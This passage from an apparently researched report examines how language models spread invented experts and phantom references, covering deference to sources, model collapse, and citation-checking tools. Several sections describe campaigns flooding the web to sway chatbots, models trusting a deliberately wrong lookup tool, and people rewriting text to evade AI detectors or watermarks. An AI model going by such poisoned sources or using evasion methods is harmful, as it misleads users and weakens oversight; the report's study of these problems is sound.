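Schuster and colleagues also let the models answer that the question could not be settled, which was correct because the prompt gave no basis for deciding. Most models rarely chose this answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave it a probability of under 2%, though Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59% when the tables had no sources.

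### When deference is reasonable

When readers can't check a claim, they should give weight to expertise, and so should a model. Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge a change of mind by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. By this standard, some of the answers counted as errors in these experiments were reasonable.

Suppose a question has ten possible answers and a model is 90% sure of one, with the other 10% spread evenly over the rest. An expert who is right 90% of the time gives a different answer. If the expert's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, the likelihood ratio in favour of the expert's answer over the model's is 0.9 / (0.1 / 9) = 81. This cancels the model's initial 81-to-1 preference for its own answer, so the model should now consider both answers equally likely.

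The calculation changes if the expert may not exist. Let e be the probability that the expert is real, and suppose that whoever invents an expert picks one of the ten answers at random. The likelihood ratio is then

L = (0.9e + 0.1(1 − e)) / ((0.1 / 9)e + 0.1(1 − e)).

| Probability that the expert is real | L | Model's own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81 | 48% | 48% |
| 90% | 41 | 62% | 32% |
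| 50% | 9 | 83% | 9% |

A 10% chance that the expert is invented halves the likelihood ratio, so the model should keep its own answer. NeoMam could not trace a third of the experts behind household advice in the tabloids, so a larger doubt would be justified there. The models' mistake is therefore to assume that an expert exists, rather than to defer to experts. They had no way to check this in the experiments, but a chatbot with a search tool often can.

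Looking up an expert is also better than judging them by their manner, which people do badly too. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* describes an event at the Cambridge Festival where four speakers presented research and the audience voted on who was lying. The two honest researchers got the most votes. One had results that seemed too good to be true, and the other worked in galactic archaeology, which sounded like an invented field. An actor posing as a climate researcher aroused less suspicion. The organisers had deliberately chosen outlandish presentations, so the event illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often people are fooled.

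### Instructions, second thoughts and search

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let repetition influence them. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original preference for credible sources. Finetuning worked better. They trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also instructed it to consider credibility. In one comparison, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for a government source.

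Asking a model to reconsider can also help. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, began with questions that a model had answered correctly every time. They added misleading text from sources ranging from friends to academic papers, and found that more authoritative sources lowered accuracy further. They also tested how well each model knew related facts. On the third of questions where this knowledge was weakest, Qwen3-30B still gave the right answer 75.2% of the time after reading a misleading source. Asking it to reason step by step first lowered this figure to 59.3%, while asking it to reconsider its answer in a second message raised it to 84.1%.

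Reconsidering did not help every model, and Qwen2.5-32B did slightly worse against misleading sources afterward. Knowledge of related facts protected models more consistently. Qwen3-30B kept 85.4% accuracy without special instructions on the questions where this knowledge was strongest. A model has few related facts to draw on for a newly invented disease.

Shapira and colleagues found that telling models not to give in to the user also made them less willing to follow trustworthy sources. The same trade-off appeared between models. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. They followed trustworthy sources 27% and 98% of the time, respectively.

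In two small open models, deference to users and responsiveness to credible sources depend on some of the same weights. When researchers set to zero 1,000 weights that contributed to deference to users, the models also became less responsive to credible sources, even when the source was correcting a mistake. Teaching a model to check whether a source exists would be better than making it distrust sources in general.

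None of these experiments tested whether a working search tool helps with that check. A search tool might make matters worse, because models tend to accept what it returns. Shapira and colleagues gave models a lookup tool that always returned a wrong answer, and its results were among the most persuasive sources. For most models, a user's mere claim that the tool had returned that answer was nearly as persuasive. A real search can also mislead a model, as when ChatGPT mistakenly confirmed the phantom reference that aarontay investigated.

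### The Pravda network and subjects with few sources

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers. Some researchers feared that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding their training data.

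Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. In their test of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They attributed these answers to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. Their results are not directly comparable with NewsGuard's rate, because NewsGuard built its questions around false claims the network had already spread.

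Some of the chatbots in NewsGuard's test linked to the network's articles, which suggests they found the articles through search. A link doesn't prove that the claim came from the linked page, but training alone can't easily explain a link to a recent article. Bixonimania also points to search, since its early spread was too fast for training and almost every page about it came from a single team. ChatGPT tends to cite Grokipedia on obscure subjects but not on well-covered ones, which is also consistent with search.

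Flooding may still matter, but through search results instead of training data. If a network publishes fifty versions of a story that nobody else covers, a search can return several of them, and the experiments on repetition suggest that this would make the story more persuasive. Both sides of the dispute would then be partly right. Flooding might also affect the weights of later models, especially for obscure claims that no other text contradicts. Researchers could separate the two routes by asking the same models the same questions with search switched off. Any false claim that remained would have to come from the weights or the wording of the question.

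A newer campaign offers another way to compare the explanations. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published a hundred unsigned reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. An advertising firm created the site to push chatbots towards pro-Israel arguments, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The column does not report whether any chatbot's answers changed. If models are swayed because they lack other sources, the site should have had little influence except on narrow questions that only its reports address, since Israeli politics is among the most heavily covered subjects on the web.

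## Model collapse and the recycling of errors between models

According to the argument's fifth premise, text that models write returns to the web and makes later models more prone to the same false claims. Researchers have mostly studied this loop as model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when developers train each generation of models on the output of the last. Their experiments show convincingly that rare facts can disappear this way, but provide much less evidence about fabricated authorities, which add false claims to the text rather than remove true ones.

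### Why copies of copies lose information

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces model collapse to three kinds of error. The main one is statistical, because any finite sample leaves some things out by chance. The second comes from a model's limited capacity. A single bell curve, for example, cannot fit data with two peaks, however much data there is. The third comes from imperfect training, since learning algorithms favour some solutions over others. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events, and by late collapse its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

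The statistical error is easy to calculate. Suppose that one document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact, and a developer draws 10,000 documents at random. The probability that none of them mentions the fact is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

For a fact in one document in 1,000, the probability is 0.005%. Suppose that a model trained on this sample writes the next 10,000 documents, repeating each fact as often as it appeared in the sample, and that later models do the same. After ten samples, the rarer fact would have disappeared from about 84% of such chains. In the other 16%, it would have become more common, averaging about six mentions.

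Variety shrinks in a similar way. Suppose that somebody draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draws 100 numbers from the new one, and continues like this. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is slightly too low, because it measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is. With 100 numbers, the estimate is on average 99% of the variance of the distribution they came from. After 100 rounds, the expected share of the original variance is therefore

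(99/100)^100 ≈ 0.37.

A typical chain keeps only about 13% of its original variance. The average is higher because a few chains drift upwards. Shumailov and colleagues proved a related theorem for an estimator that corrects the bias. With that estimator, the average variance stays the same, but the variance in almost every chain eventually shrinks towards zero.

In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that forgetting takes a long time in simple distributions if each generation sees many samples. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) estimate that with the amount of text on the web, people could train trillions of models before they noticed the onset of total collapse. Total collapse means that only one outcome is left, but a fact that appears about once in the training data can disappear in the first round, however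 large the dataset is.

### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They finetuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles divided into blocks of 64 tokens, then had it write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next generation on the resulting artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original. They continued for nine generations and repeated each experiment five times.

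The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The model trained on real text scored 34. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity rose in later generations, then fell and levelled off at about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The damage was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation. Without that data, some of the output became absurd. The ninth-generation model, given a passage about medieval church towers, wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

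The software that generated the text searched for highly probable continuations, which reduces variety even when models aren't trained on each other's output. But Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, repeated the experiment with ordinary random sampling and no human text in the prompts, and the model still deteriorated. After ten generations its perplexity had risen from 47 to 102, and its training text contained only 59% of the original rare words.

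In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, later generations produced more of the text that was probable under the first model, and also some text that the first model would never have produced. These new errors are more relevant to fabricated authorities than the loss of variety is, but the researchers did not check whether any were false claims that later generations repeated.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

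In most early experiments, each generation's output replaced the previous training data, whereas on the web new text joins the old. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two cases by training small language models from scratch on a collection of children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. The next model's error on held-out stories increased when the new collection replaced the old stories, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added it to all the earlier ones.

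The models in the second case also had more text to learn from, so the researchers tested replacing the old stories with increasing numbers of new ones. The error still increased, though more slowly. The extra text therefore did not fully explain the benefit of keeping the original stories.

They also proved a version of this result for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If E₁ is the first model's error, then after n rounds

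error when data are replaced = n · E₁
error when data accumulate ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E₁ < 1.65 · E₁.

In the second case, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total, so their noise shifts the model's estimates by about 1/i as much as before and adds about 1/i² as much squared error. The total added error therefore stays bounded however many rounds follow.

A model can lose details even when its error stays bounded. When the researchers trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulating data preserved broad features such as gender, but the models seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories. The experiments on stories can't show whether false facts spread, because the stories are fiction written by earlier GPT models.

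### Whether a small share of synthetic text does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. For a simple linear model with plenty of data, they found that

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²,

where σ² is the noise in the data, d the number of quantities to estimate, n the number of examples, p the synthetic share, and c² a measure of how far the synthetic data depart from the real. More data reduces the first term but not the second, so the error has a floor that a developer can't lower by collecting more of the same mixture.

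Dohmatob and colleagues call this floor strong model collapse, and stress that even 1% synthetic data can cause it. But because the formula squares the synthetic share, the floor at 1% is a ten-thousandth of its level with purely synthetic data. At 33%, the estimated machine-written share of English-only pages in Common Crawl, it would be about a ninth. Nobody knows c² for the web, and it probably differs by subject. In tests with small GPT-2 models, synthetic stories slowed the improvement from extra data. The researchers expected a later plateau but did not observe one.

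Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result is compatible with this one because they use "collapse" only for an error that keeps growing. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. When an image model's error doubled and then levelled off, one group called it collapse, and another called the same graph evidence that collapse is avoidable. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely under realistic conditions, but they expect models to lose some rare data, though they can't say how much. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study.

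Researchers still disagree about how much human text is needed to prevent collapse. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) reports that one real data point can be enough in some simple statistical models, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares of real data do not stop it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard assumptions, even as the real share shrinks towards zero. It also gives artificial examples in which collapse is arbitrarily fast without those assumptions.

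The disagreement is partly about what counts as preventing collapse. Le trained very simple models, which predict each word from the previous two, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After 12 generations without fresh human text, the training data contained 20% of the original rare words, compared with 49% when a tenth of the text was fresh and 86% when half was. Any amount of fresh text eventually stopped the decline, but a small amount stopped it only after half of the rare words were gone. A calculation based on word frequencies alone, like the one above for a rare fact, predicted these results almost exactly.

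*SIGMA* (2026) followed 50 generations of training, each restarted from the same base model, and found that the output narrowed slightly but steadily. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines networks of models that learn from each other. It finds that collapse depends on whether a model receives data, directly or through other models, from one that has no stable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic text can therefore avoid collapse if the model that generated it learns from stable sources.

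### What repeated training does to false claims

Most of these studies measure average error or variety, and neither measure would reveal a fabricated authority. A sentence in which Dr Elena Vasquez recommends compost tea can be as fluent as a true one. If a model learned that sentence, the model's average error over billions of tokens would hardly change.

The sampling calculation applies to true and false claims alike. An invention that starts in one document out of 10,000 has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds of sampling, so model collapse would remove most rare fabrications along with rare truths. A few would become more common by chance. This assumes that models and people repeat every claim at the rate they encounter it. An invention that fits a model's existing tendencies, such as a name it already generates often, could be much more likely to survive.

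Accumulation may also help fabrications survive. If the old web remains in the training data, the next model is trained on both a genuine article about an obscure fungus and a page naming a made-up expert on it. Schaeffer and colleagues include "appearance of hallucinated data" among their eight definitions of collapse, but note that research on accumulation has dealt with average error and has not connected it to the other definitions. The proof that average error stays bounded therefore gives no guarantee about individual false claims.

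Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* that repeated training on synthetic text reduced factual accuracy while the writing stayed fluent. They call this "knowledge collapse", and its timing depended on the format of the instructions. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses the same term for a narrowing of ideas. *SynthSentry* reports that synthetic text caused no loss of factual accuracy in a finetuning test, but the test covered only eight facts, 40 training steps and a single generation.

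Le gives the most detailed figures on individual facts. Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each to one of 50 cities, and generated sentences about them in 16 patterns, such as "X took the train back to Y". Some people appeared hundreds of times in each dataset and others about once. Le finetuned OPT-125m on this text for ten generations, mixing a fixed share of fresh, accurate sentences with text from the previous model. Between generations, Le moved a set proportion of the people to another city, which made older sentences about them false.

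Some models restarted from the original weights in each generation, and others continued from the previous generation's weights. The table gives the results with 30% fresh text, averaged over the last five generations. "Outdated" means the answer was a city where the person used to live.

| People who moved in each generation | Restarted: correct | Restarted: outdated | Continued: correct | Continued: outdated |
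|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Models trained only on fresh text got 52% to 55% right and gave outdated answers for at most 3% of people. Continuing from earlier weights helped when nothing changed, because the model could add to what it had already learned, but it also preserved old addresses. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no developer that had trained a leading model this way, so the restarted models are probably more representative of leading models.

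An outdated address is an imperfect stand-in for a fabricated claim. It was once true, and at that time all the fresh text agreed on it, whereas an invented expert's claim may start on a single page. But Le's equation for outdated answers can be adapted to such a claim. In its original form it is

z′ = (1 − φ) · σ · (u·q + z).

Here z is the share of facts for which the model has an outdated answer, z′ is that share in the next generation, q is the share it has right, and u is the share that changes. φ is the probability that fresh text supplies the current answer, and σ is the probability that copying passes on an old one. For the restarted models, the equation predicted the rate of outdated answers with an average error of 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. This excludes the most frequently mentioned people, because Le could not estimate φ and σ reliably for them.

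For a single false claim that nobody makes again independently, the term u·q drops out, and the claim survives each generation with probability (1 − φ)σ. If σ is 0.8 and fresh text supplies the truth half of the time, the claim has a 6% chance of surviving three generations. That chance rises to 44% if fresh text supplies the truth only 5% of the time, as it might on an obscure subject. These numbers are illustrative, and Le did not test the equation on fabrications. The equation also leaves out the original false page, which later models may read again if it stays online.

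Filtering text by how plausible it looks could make matters worse. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's output that the model itself considered most probable, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. In the simpler models, a filter that favoured rare words preserved more of them but also preserved the errors around them, because word frequencies don't distinguish rare truths from rare mistakes. A plausibility filter might even rank a phantom reference with common surnames and a famous journal above a genuine reference to an obscure paper.

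New text written by people may also contain no new information, because people can ask a model and write down its answer. Le studied this with a mathematical model in which a correct answer is worth 1 and people either find out a fact themselves, at a cost c, or ask a language model for free. If the language model is very accurate, more people rely on it, so less new information reaches the next language model, which is then less accurate. Accuracy settles at 1 − c, or 70% if c is 0.3, and people are then no better off than without the language model. If they can check an answer at a cost of 0.05, however, their average benefit rises from 0.70 to 0.93. Le tested these results in simulations but not with real users, and the exact figures depend on everyone facing the same costs.

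### Errors that a model learns from itself

A model's errors can also enter its weights without passing through the web. In reinforcement learning, developers reinforce a model's successful attempts at a question, including any false statements in the reasoning the model wrote before answering. For example, a model might correctly name Mount Everest as the highest mountain after writing that it is in Arizona.

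Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured the effect in six open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They extracted false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and checked how often the model chose the false statement before and after the training step that reinforced it. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements the model produced on questions outside the training set.

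Whether the model retracted the statement later in its reasoning made almost no difference. This resembles Slocum and colleagues' finding that models learned most false claims even from documents that labelled them false. Atmakuru and Goyal found a false statement in 25% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning, so training can often reinforce one. Models also became more likely to answer questions about the false statements.

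The increase is small, and choosing a statement from a list doesn't show that a model would assert it unprompted or defend it. The experiment also covered only one training run. But if reinforcement learning strengthens the false references and experts that a model invents while reasoning, some could become habitual before anybody publishes them, and removing fabricated authorities from web text would not prevent this.

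### Which parts of the loop are visible in deployed models

Outside the laboratory, deployed models have invented experts and references that people then published, and web crawls contain a great deal of machine-written text. One model's output has also reached another through search, without any new training, when ChatGPT cited the AI-generated encyclopedia Grokipedia.

The evidence that errors pass between models through training is weaker. "Vegetative electron microscopy" suggests that an error can persist across generations of models, but the phrase did not originate with a language model. Models also seem to repeat few of the phantom references already in print, though "Neuralrgb-d" may be an exception.

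The fifth premise also requires the effect to grow from one generation to the next. The experiments of Shumailov, Gerstgrasser and Le all measure change between generations, but they simulate the loop with small models. The name Elena Vasquez provides rough evidence against such growth in deployed models, since it became much less common in newer versions of Claude while pages containing it were multiplying. If Anthropic suppressed the name, as Brzozowski and Chung suspect, then a developer can interrupt the loop once it knows what to look for. Interrupting it is harder when the error is a false claim about soil that nobody has noticed.

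## Detecting invented experts, references and copied sources

People who try to detect fabricated authorities often mix up three questions: whether a machine wrote the text, whether the cited authority exists, and whether it supports the claim. A real gas engineer may ask a chatbot to tidy up her advice, and a reporter can make up a professor without AI. *Blackwell v. Eskin*, the defamation case that a lawyer in Pennsylvania misused, is real, so checking that it exists would not reveal the misuse. CiteTracer, a framework that *MuninAI* (2026) describes, therefore checks existence and support separately. Checking support takes the most work because somebody has to read the source and compare it with the claim. Most of the tools discussed here check only whether a reference exists and whether its details are right.

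### Matching references against databases

References are the easiest authorities to check because registries list most published papers. The tools that check them follow roughly the same steps.

1. Parse the reference into its title, authors, year, journal and identifier.
2. If it has an identifier, such as a DOI, look this up and compare the registered title with the cited one.
3. If that doesn't settle the matter, search for the title in databases such as Crossref, DataCite and OpenAlex.
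4. Score the closest record by how well its title, authors and year match.
5. Classify the reference as verified, partly matching, not found or not checked.

For the fourth step, Naser used

score = 100 × (0.6 · title + 0.2 · authors + 0.2 · year),

where each term lies between 0 and 1. The title term is the number of words that the two titles share, divided by the number that occur in either. Naser confirmed references that scored at least 80, called those from 65 to 79 probable, and counted the rest as hallucinated.

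The made-up reference to Lindqvist, Adeyemi and Haas shows how such a score can fail. Suppose these three people really published "Compost extracts and mycorrhizal colonisation in garden soils" in 2022. The two titles share seven of ten words, so the made-up reference scores 42 + 20 + 20 = 82 and passes. A real title with the right year and entirely invented authors also passes, with 60 + 20 = 80. But a genuine Swedish paper cited with its title translated into English may share no title words with the database record and so score only 40.

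Naser used a language model with web search to look up 75 confirmed references and 75 that the score had classified as hallucinated. The model found all of the confirmed references and eight of the others, which suggests that the score rejects genuine references more often than it accepts invented ones.

Other mistakes happen before scoring. İlter's first audit misread references in PDF files, and many tools treat a timed-out search as evidence that a paper doesn't exist. His second audit avoided both problems by using the papers' source files and recording failed searches as "not checked". Even so, the software's first pass put 49 references in the two suspicious categories (title not found, or identifier belonging to another work), and only five were fabricated. It classified the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real papers, and İlter found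 them by reading the entries.

Models often get authors wrong, so comparing authors as well can help expose invented references, but only if the search finds the real paper. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that mismatched authors accounted for most of its tool's successes. İlter's author comparison singled out only two of nine references that combined parts of real papers with invented details, partly because five had titles so altered that the search missed the real paper. *Hallucination Detector* also used an easier test, which contained no genuine references that the tool could wrongly flag.

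A person therefore has to make the final decision and needs a rule for it. Sakai and colleagues called a citation hallucinated if they could find no matching paper, or if the closest one differed in at least two important details, such as its title and authors. Otherwise, they gave the citing paper's authors the benefit of the doubt.

Naser also tested shortcuts that need no database. If at least three of the ten models cited the same work, it was real in 95.6% of cases, and if one model repeated a work when asked again, it was real in 88.9%. These checks work because models tend to invent a different reference each time. They would fail for a fabricated reference that had become common enough for several models to learn, and they would also reject many genuine but obscure papers. A small classifier that saw only a reference's text ranked a fabricated reference as more suspicious than a real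 one about 83% of the time, even for models it had not been trained on, which is accurate enough to decide which references to check first but not to reject any.

### What a flag is worth

Phantom references are rare, so even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 references are phantoms, and that a tool catches 95% of phantoms and wrongly flags 2% of genuine references. It then flags

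0.95 × 50 + 0.02 × 9,950 = 47.5 + 199 ≈ 247 references,

of which about 19% are phantoms. This is still useful, since an editor can find nearly all the phantoms by checking 247 references instead of 10,000. But nobody should reject papers automatically on this basis. If a paper has 40 references, all genuine, the chance that the tool flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%.

Current tools wrongly flag far more than 2% of genuine references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested them on 2,526 references, about 40% of them genuine. The next table applies some of the measured rates to the example of 50 phantoms among 10,000 references.

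| Method | Phantoms caught | Genuine references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the DOI only | 11 | 428 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without search | 24 | 498 | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without search | 46 | 1,602 | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with database search | 48 | 4,756 | 1.0% |
| Matching software, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 49 or 50 | 368 | 12% |

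The results in the last row are probably too favourable, because Kim and colleagues developed the matching software alongside the test. They also made most of the false references by altering real ones, so the detection rates may not hold for phantom references in actual papers. The false alarms matter more, and the researchers explain two causes.

Database search helped GPT-5.1 catch more phantom references but did not reduce its false alarms, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. No database covers everything, so a tool should flag a reference only after searching several without finding it. Models also tend to flag genuine papers published after their training data ends. Without search, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose training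 data was more recent, did not get worse on the newer papers. Changing the wording of the prompt also changed the same model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

Badalova and Mayr tested five open tools on references from three documents, 33 of them faulty and 71 genuine. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 faulty references. CheckIfExist missed only two but flagged 34 genuine ones. The sample is small, but none of the five came close to the 2% in the example. Chatbots did even worse in *GhostCite*, where 13 models judged 50 valid and 50 invalid citations and were right 38% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. ERNIE, the only one that beat guessing, identified every invalid citation but rejected 44 of the valid ones. All 13 models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones did much better in Kim and colleagues' test.

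Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. Kim and colleagues' test counts a real paper cited with the wrong conference as a hallucination. When they instead treated flags on such references as false accusations, the matching software alone did better than the combination in the last row.

Editors have responded by adding human checks. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and flagged 9,000. ICLR (2026) describes a "significant false positive rate", partly because of translated titles. At least three people looked at each paper with flagged references before the conference rejected it, and authors could appeal. Naddaf and Quill also checked the 100 most suspicious of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. They confirmed at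 least one invalid reference in 65 and couldn't decide about 13, but even in this group they found the references genuine in 22.

A correct match doesn't prove the authority is genuine either. The backdated Zenodo papers have valid DOIs, so a tool that searches DataCite would verify a reference to one of them, even if the paper lists Elena Vasquez as its author.

### Checking whether an expert exists

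No registry lists all experts, so reporters have to combine several weaker checks. The quickest is to ask the institution where the expert supposedly works. Newspapers had quoted Anne Simmons as a former royal cleaner, but Buckingham Palace has no record of her, according to Mediaweek's *Inside the media’s fake expert problem*. *The Times* and other publications later withdrew their stories. The request service Qwoted advises reporters to look up the affiliation on the institution's own website and to make sure the institution is real. Asking the institution doesn't help if it invented the expert. Global Work and Travel, for example, could have vouched for its fictional travel writer.

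Professional registers avoid this problem because the employer doesn't control them. Anyone who works on gas appliances in British homes has to be on the Gas Safe Register, so a newspaper can look up an engineer before printing their safety advice. Gardeners and travel writers have no equivalent. Waugh (2026) reports in *PR bodies launch campaign against fake experts after Press Gazette investigation* that Britain's two main public relations bodies offer their membership lists for such checks. But these lists cover the people who send out the quotations, not the experts, and membership is voluntary, so an agency's absence from them is weak evidence against it.

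An expert's publication history is most useful for detecting a fake when it is implausibly broad. Waugh describes Grace Carter of the company UK Writings, who has written about advertising technology, pet sitting and how an architect should write a CV. Dan Brown of Handy Cleaners has appeared more than 40 times in mainstream publications, on subjects ranging from human resources to smelly gym clothes. Neither answered when Press Gazette asked them to verify their identity. A long list of newspaper appearances can mislead a reporter who takes it as confirmation that the expert is real, because each newspaper may have relied on the previous ones, which is a form of circular citation.

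A reverse image search can show whether a portrait comes from a stock library. On the Toronto clinic's staff page, the image links alone revealed this. Brzozowski and Chung regard the stock photographs as unambiguous proof of fabrication, but a real therapist might leave a web designer's placeholder in place. The photographs prove only that the portraits are false, while the evidence that the therapists are invented comes from their names and missing records. AI-generated portraits have no original to find, but they sometimes contain mistakes. On another site, the portrait of an Elena Vasquez who supposedly teaches logic shows a quill floating above the desk.

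An expert's name is also evidence. The strength of that evidence is the share of invented experts who have the name divided by the share of real experts who do, and this ratio is much higher for a rare name like Elara Voss than for Marcus Chen. Brzozowski and Chung discovered by accident that invented names recur. While examining models finetuned on documents that Claude had written, they found a Dr Elena Rodriguez in five unrelated subjects. Earlier versions of Claude used that name most often, before Elena Vasquez replaced it, so a name can also be a clue to when a text was generated.

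Such a list catches only a small share of invented experts. A search for Elena Vasquez, the most frequent author of the Zenodo papers, would have found only about 5% of them. Brzozowski told Maiberg that it may soon be harder to tell which model produced a name, because pages with these names are entering every developer's training data. Newer versions of Claude use the known names less often, so anyone who relies on the method will have to keep prompting new models to update the list.

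### How newsrooms and request services responded

In April 2025 Press Gazette revealed that Barbara Santini, one of the most widely quoted psychologists in Britain, does not exist. Publishers including News UK, Reach and Yahoo News then removed or amended dozens of stories (Waugh, 2025, *Publishers delete and amend stories based on dubious experts*). A month later, Google changed its guidelines to penalise websites with fake profiles of owners or authors.

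Some reporters also changed how they check sources. *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (Waugh, 2025) describes a freelance journalist, Rosie Taylor, who received three nearly identical replies to one request, all with the same headshot. She now accepts emailed comments only from experts or press offices she already trusts, and telephones everyone else. One outlet asked an agency's client to email it directly to confirm a statement. But a phone call doesn't guarantee that a source is genuine. *The Telegraph* withdrew an interview with a supposedly rich banker struggling to pay school fees after learning that he had lied about who he was.

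Qwoted combines human vetting with software that flags accounts that send unusually many pitches in a day. Its staff handle more than 15 violations a day. It also uses the AI detector Pangram, and at first let both reporters and PR people run text through a detection tool. It has since restricted the tool for people who pitch, because some kept rewriting their text until it scored as fully human.

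Impostors have also led to stricter identity checks. Looi (2026), in *The age of impersonators and AI*, heard at a conference that *Science* had started requiring a video call with every journalist after someone impersonating a journalist appeared in its pages. Looi and his colleagues planned to confirm freelancers' identities through a channel in addition to email. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, reports that expert networks, which arrange paid conversations with specialists, have added identity checks and questions designed to trip up AI avatars.

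Nobody has measured how much these changes help. Waugh and Ponsford found the untraceable tabloid experts in early 2026, after some reporters had already become more careful. The people who invent experts have adapted too. Emma-Elizabeth Byrne, a publishing director at Gentoo Media who gave a conference talk on creating fake authors, told Waugh that the profiles now come with LinkedIn pages and that the best are almost undetectable.

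### Detectors and watermarks

AI-text detectors estimate from a text's wording whether a machine wrote it. The best ones rarely flag ordinary English prose written by people. Pangram, for example, wrongly flagged about 0.1% of newspaper opinion pieces from before ChatGPT. Detectors miss machine-written text far more often, especially when it is in a language other than English or comes from one of the newest models. Tests of detectors also tend to use text that nobody has revised to escape detection, whereas some of Qwoted's users did revise theirs.

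Conferences differ in how much weight they give AI-text detectors. NeurIPS (2026) decided to reject 178 submissions to its position-paper track, or 18.4% of the total, after checking the detector Pangram for false positives. It asked for proof that people had contributed substantially to another 123. ICLR ran two detectors on its reviews and told the editors in charge when both classified a review as entirely machine-written, but left them to judge its quality. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that the conference avoided general AI-text detectors and had a person verify every suspected breach of its ban on AI-written reviews.

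A watermark is more reliable in principle, because the developer puts a signal into the text on purpose. In the method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), software uses the preceding token and a secret key to mark part of the vocabulary as "green", then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens and compute

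z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

where T is the number of tokens, g the number of green ones, and γ the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose that γ is one half and that 140 of 200 tokens are green. Then z is 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. If somebody rewrites half of the passage, about 120 tokens are green and z falls to 2.8, a score that roughly one unmarked text in 400 would reach. Google uses a related watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. But the method can't detect text from a model without a watermark, and anyone who runs an open model can leave it out.

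Even a perfect detector or watermark would show only who or what wrote the words. Badalova and Mayr point out that AI-text detectors are unsuitable for checking references because they don't look anything up. If a detector flags an expert's comments, it is reasonable to phone the expert, but the evidence about whether the expert exists comes from the call rather than the flag. CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) advises against treating the results of verification tools as conclusive proof of what is real or fake.

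### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

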